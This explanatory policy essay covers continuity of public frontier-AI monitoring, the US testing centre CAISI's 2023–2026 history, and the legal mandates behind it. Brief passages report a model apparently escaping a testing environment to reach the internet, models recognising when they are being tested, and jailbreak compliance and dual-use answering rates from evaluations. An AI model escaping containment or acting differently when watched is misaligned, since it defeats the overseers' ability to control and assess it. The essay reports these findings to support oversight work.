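# Keeping public monitoring of frontier AI risk continuous through political change

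## What public monitoring of frontier AI is and how it can be interrupted

Public monitoring of frontier AI is the repeated measurement, on behalf of the public, of what the most capable AI models can do and the harm they cause. Public bodies test models themselves and collect reports of things that have gone wrong. The testing is done by the UK AI Security Institute in Britain and, in the United States, by CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither body existed before 2023. Governments have run comparable programmes on unemployment, crime and road safety for much longer, and have sometimes cut back or closed them.

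### Models, evaluations and incidents

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task instead of one. The definition is relative, so the models it covers change every few months. Any single measurement is soon out of date because capabilities improve quickly. In the year before the report, AI agents went from reliably finishing some coding tasks that take a programmer under ten minutes to finishing some that take about half an hour, and later models have gone well beyond that.

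A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. One example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its cyber ability (roughly, skill at finding and exploiting software flaws) was close to that of Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore came out about six months after an American model of similar overall ability and four months after one of similar cyber ability.

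A chart in the NIST (2026) web summary places leading American and Chinese models on one scale. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). If one model solves a task half the time (odds of one to one), a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves it about 91% of the time. Models can be compared this way only if they have taken common tests, or tests that somebody has linked.

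Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. These are reasons to count incidents as well. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats a 2024 definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard".

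For frontier AI, it makes sense to count hazards as incidents too. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. If nobody was harmed, this was only a hazard under the OECD's definition, but a monitoring programme that left it out would miss the kind of warning it exists to catch.

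Developers and private groups already test AI models. One argument for also having a public body do so is that policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed. Regular measurement shortens the wait. Incident reports have more practical uses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists as preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and pricing insurance.

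Few users of an AI model could carry out a serious evaluation themselves, just as few car buyers could repeat a crash test, so they also have to decide whose results to believe. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing to car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards. The comparison does not extend to standards, because the car agency can impose them, while US testing of AI models began with companies voluntarily agreeing to share details of their models.

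### From access to publication

A monitoring programme has five steps. Its staff get access to models or incident reports, take measurements, store the results, publish them, and then repeat the process.

A monitoring programme first needs access to what it monitors, and others often control that access. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page for CAISI under the name it took in autumn 2026, lists voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks. If every American developer withdrew, CAISI could still download and test open-weight models such as the next GLM, which require no agreement, but it would lose its privileged access to the closed American models that lead the field. Incident monitoring also depends on outside sources. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, as Perset and colleagues described it in 2025, finds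 its cases in reputable news outlets, so it misses events those outlets don't report. Perset and colleagues planned to let outsiders submit reports as well.

To evaluate a model, staff choose the tasks, decide what tools and how much computing power the model gets, run the test and score the answers. To measure incidents, someone has to sort each report under fixed headings so that it can be counted with others. Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible headings from four existing frameworks and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. They wanted countries to agree on these before building national reporting schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly.

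Storage gets the least attention, but unless someone keeps the test questions, the settings, the exact version of the model and the raw answers, nobody can later check a disputed score or give the old test to a new model. Publication then depends on having permission to release the results. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025), a standard guide from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, treats the power to release results without approval from policy officials as a key part of a statistical agency's mission. Repeating the tests turns a handful of findings into a record of change.

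### Continuity and independence

A programme has continuity if it passes four tests:

- It is on time: results arrive when they are due.
- It is complete: results cover the same matters as before.
- It is comparable: a reader can set new results beside old ones and learn something from the difference.
- It is public: anyone can read the results.

Statistical agencies already work to standards much like these. A 2024 rule from OMB, the White House budget office, requires them to produce "relevant and timely" information, and the National Academies expect them to meet their release deadlines and keep key figures comparable over time. Agencies can still change a series, but the National Academies ask them to give users a way to link the old figures to the new. Making that link is a technical problem in its own right for AI tests, which quickly lose their usefulness.

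Independence means that professional staff, rather than political officials or the companies being tested, decide the methods, findings and release dates. The National Academies list several violations: dictating how an agency measures, moving a release to before or after an election, suppressing or altering findings, and rewriting press releases to spin them. Creating posts that give political appointees authority over an agency's data also counts as a violation, even if no appointee has yet interfered.

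A monitoring programme can be continuous without being independent, and vice versa. Suppose a ministry publishes a score for AI hacking ability on schedule every quarter, using the same tests each time, but a minister picked those tests because the country's own models do well on them. The series is continuous but not independent. The *International AI Safety Report* is a real example of the reverse. Its writers had full discretion over the content, but the 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. The editors had sensible reasons, including leaving room for a United Nations panel, but readers could no longer follow those four subjects in the report from year to year.

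A monitoring body's independence and continuity sometimes conflict. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, making it more likely to survive.

### Six kinds of interruption

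Governments rarely end a programme outright, and several of the ways in which one can fail leave its name on the door.

- Abolition: the government closes the body or ends the series, as US departments did with the advisory committees of their transportation and education statistics offices, according to the National Academies.
- Loss of money: the budgets of federal statistical agencies have generally fallen in real terms for more than a decade, by the same account.
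- Loss of staff: CAISI lost one director after four days in April 2026 and the next after three months, as Khanna complained to the Secretary of Commerce.
- Silence: the work continues and the results stay inside government, as when CAISI reportedly received an order in June 2026 to stop publishing its findings, although assessments of two Chinese models still came out in July.
- Change of definition or scope: the reports keep coming and cover less, as when CAISI, according to press accounts that Khanna cites, left propaganda and censorship out of its latest reports on Chinese models.
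- Loss of incoming information: the people or firms who supply the data stop doing so, as households and businesses increasingly have with federal surveys.

Outsiders can spot some of these much more easily than others. Abolition fails all four tests and tends to make the news. Cuts to money and staff show up slowly, as reports become late and thinner. A change of scope is harder to see, because a report still arrives on the expected day and looks much like the last. The centre's official description doesn't help outsiders spot such a change, because the NIST page still lists "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems among the things CAISI is to assess.

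Interruptions also differ in how much a later government can repair. Silence is the most reversible, because a new administration can publish existing results if somebody kept the files. Tests that were never run are harder to make up. A laboratory can test an open-weight model years later, but a closed model may be gone once its developer retires it. Incidents also become harder to reconstruct as witnesses forget.

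A monitoring programme can also be designed to keep its results from the public. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials in June about Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed that month. The order told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber ability of advanced models, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Even if these measurements were excellent and regular, the public would have no way of knowing. A government can also withhold the rules for testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them under the freedom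 of information law.

### The American legal vocabulary

How hard a programme is to interrupt depends partly on what created it. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and a president cannot repeal it alone. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that the Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them. American law still accepts the power as part of the office.

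A valid executive order has the force of law until Congress, a court or a president undoes it, and its weak point is that a new president can revoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy through three presidents. Bill Clinton issued an order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked it in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the order Bush had issued in its place in January 2009. Both revocations came within weeks of the new president taking office. The classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 can be revoked the same way unless Congress writes it into a statute.

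An authorisation is a provision of law that lets a programme exist and receive money, and an appropriation provides that money, usually for a single year. A programme can therefore be lawful but have no money to spend. A president cannot fill the gap by executive order, because an order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated. Most federal statistical agencies have their own appropriations. The National Academies warn that when an agency is funded entirely from its parent department's budget, the department gains a great deal of leverage that outsiders cannot see.

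CAISI's director resigned in July 2026. Since then, Arvind Raman, who also runs all of NIST, has been acting director, which means he fills the post temporarily while it has no permanent holder.

### Priorities and the off switch

An elected government has a fair claim to direct this work because it answers to voters for the money and has to choose between AI testing and other spending. The National Academies, who argue for independence, accept that the law may give a department's secretary ultimate responsibility for a statistical agency, and that ending a series can be right when resources are short. Security is another reason for government direction, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Budd supported the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure. He asked it to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and,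 "to the extent possible", to let the centre's research be published.

A government has the most reason to withhold results that embarrass it. Suppose a centre runs ten evaluations in a year, three are alarming, and officials withhold two of those three. Every published report is accurate, but the public record shows one alarming result in eight, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%. Withholding results also hurts the government, because once people know that officials can do it, they have no reason to take a year with few alarming reports as good news, even when it is.

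One solution, close to what the National Academies recommend for statistics, is to divide the decisions between elected officials and professional staff. Elected officials choose the subjects and the budget, while staff choose the methods, write the findings and publish them on a date fixed in advance. This works fairly well for unemployment, where the subject barely changes from year to year. It is less reliable for frontier AI, because new models keep requiring new tests and each decision about what to test next is partly scientific and partly political. If CAISI's reports on Chinese models did stop covering censorship, an official could call that a change of priorities and a critic could call it suppression, and readers could not tell from the published reports which was right.

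## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

CAISI has had three names in three years, and in 2026 it lost two directors and was told to stop publishing its results. It kept testing AI models throughout. The events of 2026, all within one president's term, did the centre more harm than the change of president in January 2025, which had looked like the obvious danger.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

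President Biden announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023 as part of Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI. The Commerce Department set it up the next month, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an article on the conservative news site the Daily Signal. The EA Crux Project, an online wiki, says the institute was placed at NIST because of that agency's technical credibility, its record in cybersecurity standards and its reputation for non-partisan science.

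During 2024 the institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, it also published draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks, and ran a joint test with its British counterpart. In November 2024 it founded a network of similar government bodies, which now has ten members. The network's original name included the words "AI Safety Institutes". NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and credits its founding to CAISI, the name the institute took seven months after the network began.

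President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, the month he returned to office. This did not close the institute, which was by then a working office inside a much older agency. Congress had not written the institute's duties into law, so the administration could probably have shut it without a vote, but it stayed open and continued its work. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Johnson writes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that early in the new administration the staff were working informally with OpenAI and Anthropic, testing models for hacking skill and for help with building biological or nuclear weapons.

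On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators would no longer face such limits. A press release on the Commerce Department's website called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The institute was originally meant to lead American work on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Lutnick narrowed its task to producing guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems.

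It is unclear how much this changed the centre's daily work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was preparing a bill to put the centre into law, told a House hearing that the old and new versions had "many of the same functions". He thought it unhealthy for every administration to start its own agency.

The new administration gave the centre one task with a clear political use. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Khanna quotes, directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate", which left the decision to publish with officials.

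On 30 September 2025 NIST released CAISI's first results, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in November and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared on 1 May 2026.

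By that month CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in an online policy tracker, describes all of them as published, which is probably wrong. Much of the centre's work is testing models before their developers release them, and NIST's website seems to have far fewer than 40 reports. If so, the public was already seeing only part of what the centre learned.

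### A director for four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, became the centre's head. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restriction. The Secretary of War had responded to that refusal by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

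The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account, saying Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when it decided to go in another direction. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had really started the job, but neither indicates that anyone doubted his competence. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

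At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October.

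The centre must still have looked to developers as if it was expanding. On 5 May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the text describing those agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

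### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed that order, which is behind the classified testing process, a week earlier. According to the Journal's account, as relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could continue testing models and sharing its findings within government.

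The Journal's sources were anonymous. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and described Trump's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort". It is unclear from the press accounts whether the pause covered every kind of report or what would end it.

The stated reason was national security. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had at first given Mythos to only about 40 organisations because of the model's hacking ability. A detailed evaluation could show an attacker which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking.

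Rivalry inside the administration may also have played a part. The Journal called the executive order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Lutnick, whose department houses CAISI, had just imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down Mythos and a related model, Fable.

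In that dispute, the centre's staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Anthropic then announced that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted by Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). The public therefore heard a government laboratory's verdict from the company it had tested. The statement may well be accurate, but without a report from CAISI, readers could not see what the staff had tried or whether they had attached any conditions.

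### Objections, and three more reports

Senator Ted Budd, a member of the president's own party, set out his objection in a letter dated 26 June. His office released it four days later with the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The letter was addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, with copies to Bessent, Lutnick and the head of the National Security Agency, among others. Budd's argument was largely about competition with China. He said that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

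CAISI's next assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, is dated 8 July. Nothing on record links it to Budd's letter, and the June instruction may never have applied to Chinese models. On 23 July, NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the UK AI Security Institute on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The joint report shows how much a testing body can disclose without giving attackers anything to copy. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The testers also tried it on a simulated company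 network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Companies can use these figures to decide how fast to patch their systems.

A later report covered a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released on 14 August. NIST lists three model assessments from after the June instruction, all of Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report includes American models only for comparison.

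Security concerns could explain this pattern. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, so withholding results about it would hide little, whereas CAISI has access to closed American models that outsiders cannot examine in the same way. A wish to avoid embarrassment could also explain it, since an American government would welcome a report that Chinese models lag behind but might not welcome one that an American model is dangerous. The published reports are not enough to determine which motive mattered more. However, it would be hard to justify withholding a summary of an American model's scores, at the level of detail in the Kimi K3 report, on security grounds alone, because that report already gives the leading American models' averages.

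Fall resigned on 20 July, three days before the Kimi K3 report came out. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary. When the department announced the appointment in April, its spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not say the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks before the resignation, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor "in the coming weeks".

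Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons behind the removal of Burns and Fall, the disappearance of the documents on testing agreements, and the block on publishing model assessments. He assumed that the White House had forced out both directors, but the department's account of Fall's departure contradicts this. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, as the administration's own action plan had ordered. He set a deadline of 1 September. A letter from one member of Congress does not oblige a department to publish anything. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in the autumn, the White House was still not answering specific questions.

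### "Super Intelligence"

By the end of September Trump had signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that directed agencies across the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. CAISI therefore took the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST edited its website to match, so its *Super intelligence* (2017) is the old topic page on artificial intelligence with a new title.

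When the centre was renamed in June 2025, its mission changed too. This time the terminology changed but, at least at first, the technology it covered did not. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and applies it to the new term. Anyone following the centre's work over time now has to search under three names for the centre and two terms for the same technology.

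More importantly, according to the same article, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff, to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main AI testing unit, so the unit has no superior among them.

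### Closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a report, carried by ABC News, in which two former officials said the White House arrangement was informal and recent. They spoke anonymously to protect colleagues still at the centre. This report and the earlier one may describe the same change at different stages. The centre still had no permanent director, nearly sixteen weeks after the department had promised one within weeks.

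Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and might have findings altered or muted to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge. The critics' best evidence is that Cairncross, one of the two officials the staff would report to, had helped to give the June instruction. Their worry about industry influence looks weaker, because at least one leading company, OpenAI, had called for a stronger centre in the week before the halt.

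Those who expect the move to bring the centre prominence and money can point to June, when CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision even though it had tested the model in dispute. Staff who work beside the president's advisers are harder to leave out. Both predictions could come true, with CAISI's results carrying more weight inside government while fewer of them reach the public. This would be difficult to detect from outside because an informal reporting line need not appear on any organisation chart.

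The centre's publications since its renaming fit the views of Kratsios, its other White House overseer. At the hearing where Obernolte spoke, Kratsios said that CAISI should concentrate on what NIST does well, by which he meant standards. The centre has since issued recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI models. On 24 November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. The Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping. But these documents explain how to test a model or respond to an incident, and neither reports what a particular American model can do.

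Some results have come out through a private company. On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, the first test from its February 2025 partnership with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. A public monitoring programme exists to report a finding like this, but here a private company decided when to release it and how much to say.

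### What lasted and what did not

Sorted by the six kinds of interruption, the centre's record is uneven.

| Kind of interruption | What happened to CAISI |
|---|---|
| Abolition | None: the unit outlived its founding order |
| Loss of money | No cut lay behind these events, though the budget is small |
| Loss of staff | Two directors left between April and July 2026, and the post had no permanent holder in November |
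| Silence | Partial: after June 2026, new assessments covered Chinese models only |
| Change of definition or scope | The mission narrowed in June 2025, and recent reports on Chinese models reportedly omit propaganda and censorship |
| Loss of incoming information | None visible: more developers agreed to testing in May 2026 |

The unit kept its testing and its access to models from the leading American developers under two administrations, but it stopped publishing on American models, its leadership became unstable, and its name and scope changed. The administration had its own uses for the parts that survived. Officials of any party need someone who can tell them what a model like Mythos does, and the White House gave the centre's testing more weight in the same months that it cut back what the centre could publish. Reports on American models mainly serve people outside government, so an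 administration can stop them without losing any information itself.

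## Legal mandates: what a statute protects and what it leaves open

Officials do not seem to have broken any law when they told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing, because Congress had never passed a law requiring the centre to exist or to publish anything. Two bills would now give it a statutory basis, but the record of two American climate programmes suggests that a statute protects only what it specifically requires.

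### How a court enforces a reporting duty

An executive order binds agencies because the president is their superior. If an agency ignores one, the president can object, but outsiders can rarely sue. Most modern orders end with a standard disclaimer that they create no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. Biden's Executive Order 14110 had one, so even before Trump revoked the order, nobody outside government could have made the Commerce Department carry it out.

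A statute can give outsiders the power to make an agency act, usually by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a federal court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". To succeed, a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with standing, a remedy that a judge can order, and a clear legal duty, preferably with a deadline.

The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that a court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. "The Director shall publish a report" creates a clear duty of this kind, but "may publish" or a broad instruction to support American leadership does not. A deadline makes the case much easier, because without one a judge has to decide whether the delay has become unreasonable, and courts sometimes tolerate delays of years.

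To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm that the court can remedy. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court accepted that voters suffer such a harm when they cannot get information that a statute requires to be made public. Later rulings have been stricter about what harm a plaintiff must show from lacking the information. If a law requires a report only to Congress, a member of the public has a weaker claim, because the law does not require the report to be made public.

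If the plaintiff wins, the judge normally sets a new deadline and can hold officials in contempt if they ignore it. Judges are much less willing to assess the report's quality. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), a federal appeals court refused to review whether the government's reports to Congress were good enough.

Congress had required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to post on a public website, within two business days of approval, the documents that release money to agencies. OMB took the website down in March 2025, arguing that the documents contained sensitive information. Two watchdog groups sued, and a district judge ruled for them in July. The website was back in August, after five months, which is quick for a lawsuit against the government. It helped that the statute specified the documents, the deadline and the public website, which left OMB little to dispute.

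### The National Climate Assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a committee of federal agencies to send the president and Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years. The assessment must analyse the effects of global change on eight areas, including agriculture, energy and human health, and project major trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

The government completed the first assessment in late 2000, so the second was due by November 2004. The George W. Bush administration planned 21 narrower reports instead. Three environmental groups sued in November 2006 (*Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan*), and the government argued that it had discretion over the timing. In August 2007 Judge Saundra Brown Armstrong ruled that it did not, because Congress had fixed the interval. She ordered the administration to issue an overdue research plan by 1 March 2008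 and the assessment by 31 May. The assessment came out on 29 May.

The administration that had resisted the assessment therefore had to produce it while still in office. An executive order could not have forced this, since Bush could have revoked it. But the report arrived 42 months late. If an AI evaluation due in June 2026 were as late, it would appear in December 2029, when the models it described would be mainly of historical interest.

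The Trump administration went further under the same law. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer authors working on the sixth assessment and told them it was re-evaluating the report's scope. This probably did not breach the Act, which does not mention outside authors. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the sixth is not late until November 2027. Until then, the government can answer any lawsuit by saying it still intends to meet the deadline. If a case then took as long as the last one, the report would arrive in May 2031, more than two years after Trump leaves office.

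At the end of June 2025, the website that held the five existing assessments went offline. NASA first indicated that it would host them, then decided against it. Its spokeswoman said that the government had met its legal duty by presenting the reports to Congress and that NASA had no obligation to host them. She was probably right about the Act's requirement for the assessments, because a duty to submit a report does not oblige anyone to keep it available to the public. This gap in the law had no practical effect until an administration wanted to use it.

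The law also does little to protect the assessments' content. In August 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the administration was reviewing past assessments and would issue updated versions. A court could require a sixth assessment to discuss all eight areas, but it would be much harder to persuade a court that the discussion was bad science.

### The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The National Climate Assessment is backed by a recurring legal duty. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which collects yearly emissions figures from about 8,000 industrial facilities and fuel suppliers, has a weaker legal basis. In December 2007, in a one-year spending law, Congress directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to spend at least $3.5 million on developing a rule that would make companies in all sectors of the economy report emissions above suitable thresholds, and to issue the final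 rule within 18 months.

EPA issued the rule in the autumn of 2009, a few months late. It relied for its authority to demand the figures mainly on the Clean Air Act, a permanent law under which the agency *may* require companies to provide information but does not have to. Congress had therefore ordered EPA to write a rule but had not clearly ordered it to keep it in force.

The gap went largely unused for 16 years. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories of source and to suspend the remaining oil and gas reporting until the 2034 reporting year. It argued that no statute required the rest of the programme, and that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. EPA thought it had to keep only the oil and gas reporting, because a 2022 law on methane fees depended on those figures, and it proposed to suspend that reporting because Congress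 had since postponed the fees to 2034.

A rule remains in force while a proposal to lift it is pending. EPA must invite comments, respond to them and publish a final version, and opponents can then challenge its reasoning in court. EPA had not made the proposal final by the end of 2025, so companies still had a legal duty to report. An agency can stop a programme it created by rule, but this takes longer than stopping one created by executive order because the agency must first explain its decision.

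### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026, nine days after the press reported the order to stop publishing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, replaces the bill's entire text. The committee adopted it on 25 June with three additions, listed in its *Full Committee Markup*: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. None of these additions concerns publication, leadership or the bill's expiry.

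| Clause | What the text provides | Effect on interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | The Secretary of Commerce must set up the centre inside NIST within 60 days | Prevents abolition by the administration alone |
| Director | The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, appoints a qualified director within three months, with no fixed term | Permits loss of leadership |
| Evaluations | The director must evaluate American and foreign adversaries' systems, with no set number or date | Prevents a complete stop, permits long gaps |
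| Scope | The director must define the systems covered within 180 days and may revise the definition | Permits a change of scope |
| Publication | The director may publish any evaluation | Permits silence |
| Developers' information | Developers share it voluntarily and must consent before it becomes public | Encourages supply, permits silence |
| Expert hires | The Secretary may appoint up to 15 people outside the normal pay rules | Helps against loss of staff, within the cap |
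| Money | The bill authorises a yearly sum that Congress must still appropriate | Permits loss of money |
| Annual report | The Secretary reports to two committees of Congress | Limits silence towards Congress only |
| Sunset | The whole section ends after five years | Permits abolition by inaction |

The establishment clause is the firmest, since neither a new president nor a new Secretary could lawfully close the centre. The bill also keeps the centre inside NIST. The Secretary may study moving it elsewhere in the Commerce Department but must send any such study to Congress. The main text names it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but the entry for the table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

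The bill would have done little to get reports published in June 2026. It says the director "may" publish, which a court cannot enforce, so nobody could have sued for the missing reports. It does give the choice to the director, not the White House, and a determined director could have cited that wording and published anyway. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can overrule a decision that Congress has assigned to an official. The question would probably never reach a judge, because the Secretary could dismiss the director and appoint someone more compliant.

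The latest text has weaker publication requirements than the draft it replaced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft of 16 June, required the director to publish any standards, guidelines and best practices the centre helped develop. The replacement dropped that duty, and the only publication it still requires from the director is the definition of the systems covered. It also added a clause requiring publications to follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as the director finds practicable. Such scientific review can protect a report from political editing, but it can also give officials a respectable reason to delay it.

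The consent clause could make CAISI less likely to publish results on American models. It covers "any information shared with or provided to" the director by a company able to develop or evaluate the systems covered. Scores that CAISI produces itself arguably aren't covered. But a developer that lent an unreleased model for testing could claim that the model's score reveals information the company supplied, and a cautious government lawyer might agree. CAISI can test open-weight Chinese models without borrowing them, so it could publish those results without anyone's consent. The bill would therefore leave in place, and might reinforce, the pattern of the second half of 2026, when new assessments covered only Chinese models.

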